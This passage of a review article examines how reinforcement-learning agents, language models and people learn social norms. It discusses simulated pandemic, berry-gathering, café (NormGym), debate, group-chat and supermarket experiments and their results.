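- In the Tell society, they can also send a message that explains what the penalty for a violation would be. The receiver treats this as a possible future sanction with half the weight of a real one.
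- In the Emote society, they can also show approval or disapproval, which affects the receiver's reward immediately.
- In the Nest society, they can also give hints. A hint affects the reward immediately, like an expressed emotion, and also counts as a possible future sanction with 30% of the weight of a real one.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave agents in every society except Primitive the same total chance of a reaction, 38%. In the Penalty society all of these reactions are sanctions. In the other three, 20 percentage points are sanctions and 18 are the softer kind. The results are averages over 20 runs, after 100,000 steps of training:

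| Outcome | Primitive | Penalty | Emote | Tell | Nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 46.3% | 77.6% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 97.5% |
| Dead | 41.0% | 19.8% | 29.1% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Vaccinated | 82.4% | 36.7% | 32.7% | 35.3% | 93.6% |
| Infected agents who stay at home | 61% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Four of the five societies pass the study's 90% threshold for a norm of self-isolation. Nest agents also develop a norm of vaccination without having it imposed on them. The large differences in deaths are probably due more to vaccination than to isolation, since the four societies with sanctions differ little in how many infected agents stay at home.

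Vaccination is surprisingly rare in the Penalty, Emote and Tell societies, given that most agents in the Primitive society get vaccinated without any communication. One possible reason is that the norm also bans infected agents from the clinic, and other agents mistake a healthy agent for a sick one 20% of the time. A healthy agent on its way to get vaccinated therefore risks a sanction, and agents in these societies may have learned to avoid the clinic as a result. It isn't clear why Nest agents escaped the problem.

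Tzeng and colleagues conclude that norms emerge fastest with hints, and that the Nest and Emote societies pass the 90% threshold before the others, but they don't report how many steps any society takes to do so. Their plots follow the course of a simulated pandemic, which lasts 2,000 steps and stabilises within 1,500, so a faster rise may partly reflect how the disease spreads. The agents also share one policy, so 100,000 training steps with 100 agents can provide up to 10 million individual experiences.

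The advantage of hints also comes partly from how the designers defined them. A hint affects the reward twice, once immediately and once as a warning, while a message acts only as a warning. Agents in these societies communicate the same number of times, but the total effect on learning may differ. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) summarises the study as showing that both messages and hints enforce norms faster than sanctions alone. The results support this for hints, but the Tell society did no better than the Penalty society on any outcome in the table.

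### Agents that sanction themselves

A population can settle quickly on a norm that treats some of its members badly. Woodgate and colleagues designed their RAWL·E agents to avoid this. The agents follow the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which is to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Four agents gather berries on a grid and can eat them or throw them to each other. In one scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments produce more than others.

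Each agent is a deep Q-network with two additional modules. The ethics module compares the well-being of the worst-off agent before and after each action, where well-being is the time an agent has left to live, given its health and the berries it carries. The agent gives itself a reward of 0.4 if this minimum rises, and a penalty of 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did something else. This penalty rule is stricter than the paper's general formula, which penalises an agent only if the minimum falls. The norms module records which actions the agent takes under which conditions, and counts a behaviour as a norm once all four agents have adopted it.

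The rewards explain much of what these agents learn. An ordinary agent in the comparison group gets 1 point for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one to another agent, so eating is better in the short term. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.8 for eating, or 0.4 if it could have helped the worst-off agent instead, and 0.9 for throwing a berry that does help. The ethics module therefore makes throwing more rewarding than eating only when it would help the worst-off agent.

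One norm that emerged is that an agent with high health and a medium supply of berries throws one to a neighbour with low well-being. In the allotment scenario, agents used such cooperative norms about 42 times on average, compared with 26 in ordinary societies. The lowest well-being of any agent rose from 7.18 to 10.82, and total well-being rose from 51.5 to 59.8. The Gini index of well-being, which is 0 when all agents are equal, fell from 0.20 to 0.10. The societies survived slightly longer, 48.2 of a possible 50 steps instead of 47.4. The total number of berries eaten did not change significantly, so the main gain was in how the agents shared them.

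Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps for each society but did not measure how long the norms took to emerge. Unlike the other agents in this section, theirs punish only themselves. The penalty resembles guilt, and each agent needs to know everyone's well-being to calculate it. An agent could therefore learn to share in a group that didn't care whether it shared, so the result is more about building in a moral principle than about learning what a community demands.

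### Where the work went next

Since 2025, researchers have drawn on these studies more for their ideas than for their measurements of learning. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) cites the poisonous-berry and public-sanctions experiments as the field's empirical work and uses evolutionary game theory to develop a corresponding theory, in which norms are correlated equilibria. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* describes a broader shift from explaining how norms emerge to designing agents that produce good ones. For that purpose, the final outcome matters more than the number of steps needed to reach it.

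In the berry game, researchers wanted to understand how arbitrary norms affect a society. Li and colleagues have since used such norms to test single newcomers, and *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 of them, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", to test language models. In both cases the community already has its norm, so these tests don't measure how long a population takes to learn to enforce one. The most detailed evidence on that is still the learning curves from 2020 to 2023, which come from agents with small networks in simple grid worlds.

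## Newcomers tested on unknown norms: networks, language models and people

In the berry game, agents had to learn a taboo while their neighbours were still learning to enforce it. A newcomer to an established community has a simpler problem, because the norm is already fixed and nearly everyone follows it. Li and colleagues released NormGym in November 2026 to test this case. They gave much the same tests to networks trained from scratch, language models and people, although the three groups' prior learning differed a good deal.

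### Fifty norms in ten rooms

The café is one of ten NormGym layouts, which also include a bank, a library and a post office. Each holds 6 to 10 agents in orange, green or blue shirts. The colours mark social groups, which matter under some of the norms. The 50 norms fall into four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door. Agents may sit only in the top-left seats. |
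| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns. Agents on the outer ring must walk clockwise. |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs two cells to the right of the counter and then straight back. The queue zigzags. |
| Allocation | 11 | Only one agent at a time may be in a marked zone. Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right. |

Language models and people first spend 200 steps in the café under one norm. One background agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can watch another agent being sanctioned. Agents leave when they finish their errands, and others replace them. When the newcomer finishes, it gets a new errand but keeps its memory. At every step, a language model writes down its guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

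The last guess then stays fixed for six test episodes of up to 100 steps, three in the café and three in one of the other layouts. Over 50 norms, this gives 150 tests in the café and 150 elsewhere. A route planner that ignores the norm finishes every errand but has a joint success of 0%, because the direct route always breaks the norm. The same planner reaches 100% when it knows the norm.

### A million steps per norm

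Each from-scratch network trained on its norm for a million steps, or 5,000 episodes of 200 steps, all in the café. Li and colleagues compared two kinds of network. One is fully connected and treats its inputs as a flat list. The other first passes the map through convolutional layers, which pick out local spatial patterns. They also trained each kind without penalties, and with an additional reward for moving towards the current goal.

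| Training reward | Network | Café: task success | Café: joint success | Elsewhere: task success | Elsewhere: joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and penalties | Fully connected | 10.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Goals and penalties | Convolutional | 16.0% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Goals only | Fully connected | 100.0% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Goals only | Convolutional | 98.3% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 4.0% |
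| Goals, penalties and progress | Fully connected | 39.0% | 8.7% | 19.0% | 1.3% |
| Goals, penalties and progress | Convolutional | 54.7% | 7.3% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

Task success gives half credit for completing one of the two goals.

Without penalties, the networks learn the errand almost perfectly. They also comply with the norm in 10 and 13 of the 150 café tests, although their reward doesn't depend on it. After a million steps of training with penalties for each norm, the numbers are only 12 and 19. With one training run per norm, differences this small could be luck.

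The penalties did have a large effect on the networks, which mostly stopped doing the errand. In the café tests they waited on about 55% of steps, and in about one episode in five they did nothing but wait. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks were avoiding the penalties for violations. This fits the incentives in the café, where an agent that knows only a route with two violations does better by standing still. But the version without penalties also dropped the 5-point collision penalty, so the comparison can't show how much of the waiting was due to the norm. Despite the waiting, there was still a collision in about 64% of the networks' café tests.

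The few errands that the networks completed were mostly compliant. At least 75% of the errands completed by the fully connected networks were free of violations, as were at least 79% of those completed by the convolutional networks. These lower bounds assume that none of the task credit came from half-finished errands. The successes came from the easier norms. On access norms in the café, joint success was 33.3% for the fully connected networks and 44.4% for the convolutional ones, which also succeeded in three of the 33 allocation tests. On the 27 procedure and coordination norms, neither kind of network completed any errand without a violation. An access norm depends only on which cell the agent enters, so a penalty for entering a cell means the same thing every time. Under a queueing norm, whether the agent may enter a cell depends on where everyone else is standing.

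### What the training curves show

Returns during training rose from large negative values and levelled off near −20 per episode. In the last 20,000 steps, they averaged −25.4 for the fully connected networks and −20.8 for the convolutional ones. An agent that waits through all 200 steps gets −20, while one that completed compliant 40-step errands back to back would get 80. Li and colleagues caution that a mix of completed goals and penalties could also produce a return near −20, but the test results suggest that much of the return came from waiting.

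The end of this curve gives little reason to expect that another million steps of the same training would help. An agent that mostly stands still and makes a random choice 5% of the time will rarely complete a compliant errand by accident, so it gets few successful examples to learn from.

Li and colleagues tested the networks at intervals during training, in the café and in two modified versions of it. They also tracked the networks' error in predicting future reward, but this is a poor measure of norm learning because each network partly predicts its own later estimates, and the target changes as it trains. For the final tests, they always used the networks from the end of training, which avoids choosing a version that happened to do well.

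The progress reward, meant to make the errand easier to find, adds 6 points for each step toward the agent's goal and subtracts 6 for each step away. Task success more than tripled in the café, but joint success barely changed for one kind of network and fell for the other.

The size of the progress reward may explain this. A direct 20-step trip with two violations returns −22 under the original reward. If every step brings the agent closer to its goal, the progress reward adds 120, for a total of 98. This makes breaking the norm twice far better than waiting. A compliant trip is better still, but the agent has to discover it first, and it loses 6 points for each step it takes away from the counter to reach the back of a queue. It earns these points back only later, as it moves forward.

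These results show that one standard algorithm failed with one penalty weight and one set of training settings. An agent might learn considerably more in a million steps if it had a network with memory, a lighter penalty at the start or a better way of exploring.

### Information missing from the network's inputs

The norm about visiting a marked zone before sitting is not the only one that depends on information missing from the inputs, which no amount of training can supply. The network sees the current scene and each agent's last move, but no earlier history. The published list of inputs also omits the newcomer's own social group, although it includes everybody else's. Comparing this list with the definitions of the norms gives the following cases:

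| Norms | Missing information | Can the network still comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Move at most two turns in a row, or at most three | Whether it moved two or three turns ago | Yes, by alternating moves and waits, which is slower |
| Visit a marked zone before sitting | Whether it has already been there | Only if its position, direction or the time left gives this away |
| Five norms that forbid moving on certain turns | The turn number, except as the fraction of the episode left | Probably, by moving only just after everyone else has paused |
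| Six norms that assign doors or seats by group | Its own group | In about one test in three, by luck |
| Only one group at a time in a marked zone | Its own group | Yes, by entering only when the zone is empty |

The fraction of the episode left could mislead the network. Training episodes last 200 steps and tests last 100. If the fraction is relative to each episode's own limit, one test step reduces it as much as two training steps. A network that learned to recognise even turns from this input would then treat every test turn as even.

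Missing information still explains only a small part of the failure. Each norm has three café tests, one for each group the newcomer can belong to. A well-trained network should fail about 12 of its 150 tests because of the six norms about doors and seats, and up to three more because of the marked-zone visit. It could then pass at most about 90% of the tests. If it also lacked the information to pass any tests of the five turn norms, or of two norms about the order of filling seats that may depend on people who have since left, it could still pass up to 76%.

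### Language models and people

Li and colleagues tested seven language models. Three were Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind. The other four were small models with publicly available weights, and Ministral-3-8B did best among them.

| Newcomer | Steps under the norm before the test | Joint success, café | Joint success, elsewhere | Task success, café |
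|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 200 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Convolutional network | 1,000,000 | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Best person for each norm | 200 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | None needed | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

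GPT-5.6 Sol fails 56% of the café tests when it has to discover the norm and 9.3% when it is told the norm. Telling it the norm therefore eliminates about five-sixths of its failures, so it has much more trouble inferring the norm than following it.

Opus 5's lead comes entirely from the café's coordination tests, which involve queues. It succeeded in 32 of the 48, compared with 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the other three families of norms combined, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, with 56 successes to 51. A different mix of norms could have reversed the ranking.

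The language models also applied what they had learned to new rooms much better than the networks did. A rule such as "leave by the left door" applies in a library as easily as in a café, whereas a network trained in one room faces an unfamiliar map in another. Even without penalties, the networks' task success fell from nearly 100% to between 24% and 34% in new rooms, so much of this drop is unrelated to norms.

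Despite their pretraining, all four small models did worse in the café than the networks trained from scratch. The weaker models also made the other customers take longer to reach their goals and earn less reward.

The human score of 88.0% is based on the best result for each norm, as reported by Li and colleagues. Fifty people each tried two of 25 randomly chosen norms, so about four people attempted each norm. The results by family are consistent with complete success on 22 of the 25. If each person had only a 50% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed on about 94% of norms. The score is therefore good evidence that people could solve the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but it provides little evidence of how an average person would do.

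As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published NormGym results for newer models, so the best current ones may score higher than 55.3%.

### Why 200 steps and a million steps give no clean ratio

We can say that language models learn norms 5,000 times faster than networks trained from scratch only if both reach the same level. None of the networks' overall results came close to 55.3%, so nobody knows how many steps they would need to get there, or whether they ever would.

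The learners also had different things to learn. A language model already understands instructions such as "go to the counter", and its text prompt explains the moves, the collisions and the rewards. The prompt also states that a red cross marks a violation of a social norm and that the model's goal is to work out the norm. The network has to discover how to reach the counter, and it isn't told that the 20-point losses follow a single rule. The 200 steps do not include any of the text and images the language model learned from beforehand.

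Their inputs also differ. A language model gets an image of the room, a written list of positions, and a record of its last ten steps and up to five earlier occasions when it was sanctioned. The network has no such record. A visit to the marked zone drops out of the language model's record after ten steps unless the model mentioned it in its more recent reasoning.

The test conditions are closer but not identical, because the language model keeps a memory of the current test and can react to a sanction even though its stated belief is fixed. Reacting doesn't inflate its joint success, since one violation fails the test.

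A fairer comparison would give a pretrained model and a network with memory the same observations and measure how many steps each needs to reach the same joint success. It would still have to report pretraining separately, because there is no simple way to convert pages of text into steps in a café.

### Which evidence changes a model's belief

Li and colleagues scored each of the 70,000 beliefs that the seven language models stated during the learning phase, on a scale from 1 (an unrelated rule) to 7 (the correct rule). The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps, a quarter of the learning phase, but little after that, although the models continued to break the norm and receive sanctions.

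Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw others commit violations, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. Every violation in NormGym draws a sanction, so seeing one such move go unsanctioned was enough to disprove the rule. The model saw other agents make 173 of these moves without a sanction between steps 40 and 96, but it revised its belief only after it received a sanction itself.

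The way the experiment presented the evidence may account for some of this difference. The prompt described the newcomer's own sanctions in words, and the memory recorded them. Another agent's sanction appeared only as a red cross in the image for one step. The memory listed the other agents' positions but not their sanctions, so a model that overlooked the cross could not learn from it later. This can't fully explain the 173 moves, because their lack of consequences was visible over many steps, but a test that recorded everybody's sanctions equally would be more informative. People said that they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence, but the experiment did not measure what they actually relied on.

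The final beliefs often contained invented rules too. Under one norm about a bend in the queue, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added an exit route and areas to keep clear. Of the separate rules in its final beliefs, 43% were invented like these and another 29% only restated the task. An invented rule may not cause a violation, but it can send the agent on an unnecessary detour.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored the beliefs, including its own. Li and colleagues asked 30 people to review 300 of the scores, and the reviewers agreed or strongly agreed in about 70% of cases. They saw each score and the reason for it before responding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

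### Training a model to infer norms

If models neglect some of the evidence, training might teach them to use it. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with no joint successes on the norms they held back for testing. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, with separate training for each family. Four versions practised different tasks:

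| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% to 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a compliant action | 26.0% to 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% to 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% to 70.2% | 13.7% |

Every version improved a great deal at what it practised, even on new norms, but little of this carried over to the full test. The 13.7% figure is seven successes in 51 café tests, three for each of the 17 norms. Task success also rose, from 23.5% to 44.1% for the best version, so part of the gain may come from finishing more errands. The trained models still barely changed their beliefs after watching others.

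The practice tasks leave out some of what a newcomer has to do. In each one, the model gives a single answer based on a history that somebody else collected. In the café, it has to choose where to go and what to watch, and a wrong early belief affects the evidence it collects later. The experiment used only one small model, with one training run per task and family, and larger models might transfer more.

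### A debate that excludes rule-breakers

*Reading the Room*, from October 2026, tests newcomers on norms of language instead of movement. Two background agents and a newcomer, all language models, discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds each. The background agents know a norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message. If the newcomer's latest message complies, they share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise they reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first, but takes part more and more often over the 50 debates.

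The sanction is harder to interpret than a red cross because it applies to a whole message, which could be wrong in many ways, and because it looks like an ordinary refusal to talk. A sanctioned newcomer also loses only the help it would have received, so one that does well alone has less reason to learn the norm.

A newcomer whose only help was a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it used Claude Sonnet, a leading model. Its answers were correct less than 30% of the time. *Reading the Room* concludes that memory alone is not enough and that a language model needs a separate component for inferring norms.

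The idea of such a component comes from *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024). In its simulated farming village, chieftains announce which fruit to harvest, and the villagers obey only one of them. The newcomer, based on GPT-4, predicts whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise an action. It then gives more weight to the chieftain whose judgements match the villagers'. Its behaviour settled within four to eight time steps, and it picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time. It learned this quickly because the chieftains state the rule, so the newcomer only has to work out whom to obey.

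*Reading the Room* has no chieftains, so its modules must find the rule in the messages themselves. Each one rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out:

- **Direct Edit** shows a language model examples of the background agents' conversations and asks it to make the message fit.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes a description of the norm, then edits the message to follow it.
- **Contrastive** compares compliant messages with ones that met a refusal.
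- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each background agent believes the norm to be, and combines these estimates into one rule.

Direct Edit, the simplest module, worked best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit depended heavily on its underlying model, following the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B but only 6% with Qwen3 8B. A wrong description of the norm probably did more harm than none, because the module applied it to every message. These averages include the early debates in which the newcomer mostly watched, so they don't show how many debates it needed to learn a norm.

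Norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase were easiest, at 61%, while norms that required an exact count reached only 17%. Some of these failures are in execution, since a model can know that it must use the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Other differences are hard to explain by what the norm requires. With Direct Edit and Qwen3 8B, for example, the newcomer learned to begin with the invented word "gramblix" in 62% of cases, but with "zorbax" in fewer than 2%.

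The prompts also put some modules at a disadvantage. The Contrastive module's editor must produce plain text without special characters, yet a third of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind module's instructions are to ignore differences in length, which rules out learning a norm of writing fewer than 30 words.

A similar problem affects the comparison with memory alone. Most of the modules' prompts state that the group has a hidden norm or criterion, and Direct Edit's prompt calls for consistency with the group. The prompt for the newcomer with memory alone contains no such hint and only advises finding constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others won't engage. The modules' advantage may therefore come partly from these hints. A newcomer with the same memory and one extra sentence about a possible norm would have been a useful control.

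### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Some background agents in *Reading the Room* have personal habits unrelated to the norm. In one test, the norm was to use a lightning bolt, but individual agents also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that all four were compulsory. The combinations of module and model that followed the norm best generally also copied the most habits. The two modules designed to take sanctions into account copied somewhat less.

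Copying everything is a reasonable strategy as long as it has no penalty. A message with all four features always gains access to the discussion, so the newcomer never finds out that three of them are unnecessary. To learn this, it has to leave something out and risk a refusal. The modules didn't plan such experiments, although two are enough if exactly one of the four features is the norm. The newcomer can first send a message with only two of the features to find out which pair contains the norm, then send one with a single feature from that pair to identify it.

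A second test limited messages to 200 words and gave the background agents elaborate habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so copying them left less room for anything else. Although the newcomer and its modules were told about the limit, accuracy and compliance fell steeply in nearly every combination, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. *Reading the Room* contrasts this with experiments in which young children copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a downside.

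In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a similar distraction better. Li and colleagues tested it with an unenforced habit, such as alternating between moving and waiting, on eight norms that it had already solved perfectly. The model kept its perfect score on six and never mistook the habit itself for the norm. Under a norm that forbade the bottom door, however, it interpreted the agents' pauses as a rule about queueing and right of way. The better result could reflect a stronger model, clearer sanctions or the choice of norms the model already found easy, so the two experiments don't necessarily conflict.

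### Norms in group chats

Two studies from the company Humalike suggest that leading models can learn more from other people's behaviour than the café results imply. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, placed six models in simulated group chats with a hidden norm, for 1,000 episodes each. The other participants, played by a language model, reacted when the newcomer broke the norm. After about 84% of these sanctions, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its manner within three turns. Across all models, such repairs followed direct criticism 80% of the time and mocking imitation 61% of the time. A model may make a repair without having learned the norm, since it only has to notice the disapproval to apologise.

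Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated a breach less often when they had seen more examples of the norm before first breaking it (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The four open-weight models showed no such relationship. The two models may have learned from others' compliance, which hardly changed beliefs in NormGym. But a norm that suits a model's usual style could produce the same pattern, because the model would first break it only after many examples and seldom break it again.

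*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested language models without sanctions. A model reads a chat in which others follow the norm two or three times, then writes one message. Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of 38 scenarios, and in 81.6% when the prompt added that there might be a repeated local pattern or norm. With the same hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 36.8% to 84.2%, but GPT-5.5 improved only from 34.2% to 36.8%, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

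For some models, much of the difficulty is realising that there is a norm to look for. This supports the suspicion that the modules in *Reading the Room* benefit from being told that one exists. But that difficulty can't explain the failures in NormGym, where every prompt asked the model to infer the norm.

The chat results are less certain than the café results because a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified which messages complied. Its labels matched a human check on 85% of a sample, and where they differed, the model's were usually stricter. With only 38 scenarios, Fable 5's true rate with the hint could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. The norms also concern familiar matters such as apologies and praise, so a model may have already seen the custom in training, which is much less likely with the café's arbitrary norms.

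## What is saved by watching others or being given the norm

The café networks started with no knowledge and trained for a million steps on each norm, while the language models had already learned a great deal from text. Other agents get more specific help, such as demonstrations, a list of candidate norms, an expert to follow or a norm that a designer has written down. This help can shorten learning enormously, but somebody usually has to prepare it first.

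### A supermarket with and without demonstrations

In Scheutz and Little's simulated supermarket, a grid of 19 by 23 cells, the simplest task is to reach the shopping baskets from anywhere in the store. A Q-learning agent that starts from scratch takes about 1,500 episodes to learn to do this reliably. Each episode lasts up to 100 steps, so the total is at most about 150,000 steps.

A harder task is a complete shopping trip, in which the agent must fetch a basket, collect everything on a list, pay and leave. At the start of training, an agent learning from scratch may commit more than 50 norm violations per episode. The simulation monitors 12 norms, including bans on shoplifting, taking another customer's cart and standing too close to somebody. Two others forbid bumping into walls and into objects such as shelves, so many of the early violations may just be collisions. Scheutz and Little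 describe rewards of 100 points for completing each part of the trip and −1 otherwise, with no penalty for violations. The figure of 50 therefore shows how often an untrained agent may violate norms, but not how quickly penalties would improve its behaviour.

For the basket task, they also trained an agent that first watches 1,000 demonstrations. An algorithm turns these into rules for each cell:

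1. The first action that a demonstrator takes in a cell becomes obligatory there.
2. If a later demonstration shows a different action in the same cell, both actions become permitted and neither is obligatory.
3. Any action that no demonstrator has taken in a cell counts as forbidden.

For example, if one shopper goes north from the entrance and another goes east, the agent may go either way and uses Q-learning to find out which is better, but it never tries going south.

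Of the 437 cells, 88 are inaccessible or already next to the baskets. The algorithm found a single obligatory action for 278 of the remaining 349, or 80%. With these rules, the agent completed nearly every episode from the start of training, and Scheutz and Little report that it committed no violations.

### What the demonstrations cost

The demonstrator was itself a Q-learning agent. It had trained for 2,500 episodes and lost 50 points for every violation, so the second agent avoided violations partly because the first had already committed them. Together, the training and the demonstrations took 3,500 episodes and saved the second agent about 1,500. Any number of newcomers can use the same demonstrations, so at this rate three or more newcomers would need less total experience than if each learned from scratch, even counting the demonstrator's episodes. Where human customers already know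 the norms, the demonstrations might take little more effort than recording them.

The second agent's fast start may also come more from copying a route than from learning norms. A trained agent that always takes its highest-valued action takes the same action every time it reaches a given cell. The algorithm then marks that action as obligatory, even if others would have been equally acceptable. In 278 cells, the learner has no decision to make. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligation" may just be the best move. They plan to compare the learner with an agent that simply imitates the demonstrator, which would show how much the distinction between obligations and permissions adds.

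The method also depends on actions having predictable results. Every action in the simulation succeeds, so the agent never leaves the cells it has seen in demonstrations. If a collision pushed it into an unfamiliar cell, every action there, including leaving, would count as forbidden. Mistakes by the demonstrator are another risk. The algorithm never withdraws a permission, so a single violation among 1,000 demonstrations would make that act permanently acceptable. Scheutz and Little note that Q-learning agents still commit some violations after training.

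Rules about individual cells don't carry over to a store with a different layout, so a second algorithm looks for more general obligations by comparing complete shopping trips. It finds places that all the shoppers visited and checks which facts changed between those places. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point hold a basket, put something in it, pay and reach the exit. These rules would apply in any supermarket. But putting food in the basket is the purpose of the trip, and the algorithm can't distinguish what shoppers want from what the community demands.

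### Inferring a rule from what others do

Oldenburg and Tan's learner starts with a list of 68 candidate norms, an advantage like the one in the earlier calculation with 50 candidates. It gives each candidate a probability, initially 5%, and follows a norm once its probability reaches 95%.

A simplified example with their settings shows how one observation changes a probability. Suppose a candidate norm forbids taking apples from other agents' land. The learner sees a neighbour next to such an apple, where the neighbour can either take it, for 1 point, or walk past, for nothing. The learner assumes that others choose each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value to them. Without the norm, the probability of walking past is

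e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27

If the norm exists, breaking it has a cost of 1, which cancels the value of the apple. Both actions are then worth 0, and the probability of walking past is 0.5. When the neighbour does walk past, Bayes' rule gives

P(norm | walks past) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

When the learner sees a neighbour leave the apple, its belief in the norm rises from 5% to about 9%, and after ten such observations it exceeds 95%. If the neighbour takes the apple, the belief falls only to about 3.5%, so one violation doesn't rule out the true norm.

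This learner treats other agents' compliance as evidence of a norm, whereas compliance hardly affected the language models' beliefs in the café. It can learn without sanctions and without breaking norms itself. Oldenburg and Tan placed it with three experienced agents who followed five norms about apples, property, payment and cleaning a river. Averaged over 13 runs, it learned most of these norms within 300 steps. One exception was the norm that a farmer must pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to deliver them and often failed, so the learner's belief in this norm averaged only about 40% at the end.

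The learner also acquired many norms that did not exist:

| Steps | True norms learned | Share of accepted norms that are true | Approximate number of false norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% | 1 |
| 150 | 57% | 43% | 4 |
| 225 | 79% | 34% | 8 |
| 300 | 83% | 32% | 9 |

The last column is a rough estimate from the average percentages. Some false norms described situations that never arose. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from becoming more than 55% dirty, and the learner inferred that nobody may move when it is. Other false norms overlapped with true ones, because the learner updates each candidate separately. After it accepts a rule for when the river is 30% dirty, it still gives the same evidence as much weight in judging a rule for when the river is 40% dirty.

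False norms can make an agent needlessly cautious, but a learner that waits for 95% confidence may break true norms in the meantime. Oldenburg and Tan don't report how often such violations happened. A lower threshold would presumably prevent some of them but lead the learner to adopt more false prohibitions.

The paper contrasts the 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms from sanctions without a model of the world. The Bayesian learner starts with both a world model and the list of candidate norms, so the comparison shows their combined benefit. The learner also does more computation per step, because it must plan what a compliant agent would do under each candidate norm.

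### Passing norms to new agents

Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms persist when experienced agents die. They used six agents with fixed lifespans, three of which knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a new one with a 5% belief in every norm replaced it.

A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Every newcomer could learn it from the other five agents. But the population forgot all the obligations, which applied only to agents in a particular role, even when agents lived for 600 steps, twice the length of the earlier learning episodes. Each role had two agents, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from.

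The agents' way of handling uncertainty probably contributed. Every ten steps, they randomly chose which norms to follow, with probabilities set by their current beliefs. If an agent is 90% sure that it must clean the river, and cleaning takes 30 steps, it has to choose the obligation three times in a row and finishes only 73% of the time. Others then see less cleaning and become less sure of the norm. An agent that is 70% sure would finish only 34% of the time.

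This decline can happen even when nobody wants to break the norm. It suggests that learning quickly from observation depends on having enough neighbours who reliably demonstrate the norm. Prohibitions make this easier because every agent that refrains demonstrates it.

### Learning from experts nearby

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent doesn't assume that its neighbours' behaviour is informative, so placing it among experts may not help. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a game called Goal Cycle, in which agents on a small grid have to visit three identical tiles repeatedly in a hidden order. The first tile an agent reaches in an episode always earns 1 point. After that, the agent earns 1 point for each tile it visits in the correct order and loses 1.5 for each it visits out of order.

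The order poses much the same problem as an arbitrary social norm, because the agent can't see which tile is allowed next and gets a penalty for a wrong guess. It isn't a social norm itself, since nobody enforces it.

Agents that trained alone all learned to stop after one tile, for a return of 1. With three tiles there are two possible orders, so a random guess at the second tile loses 0.25 points on average. One guess reveals the order, and an agent that used this information could soon make up the loss. But an agent that hasn't learned to use it loses another 0.25 points on average with each further guess, so, like the café networks, it does better by doing nothing.

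Standard agents did no better with experts around them. Their learning rule strengthens actions that led to reward, and an expert's success brings the observer no reward. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict the next image it would see. When an expert moves, the prediction is wrong unless the network has learned something about how experts behave, so this training pushes it to represent their movements even when it earns no reward.

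With this addition, most agents learned to outperform the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the tiles and took any penalties, then followed once the expert had found the order. A newcomer to a community could avoid sanctions in a similar way, as long as someone else was still exploring or already knew the norm.

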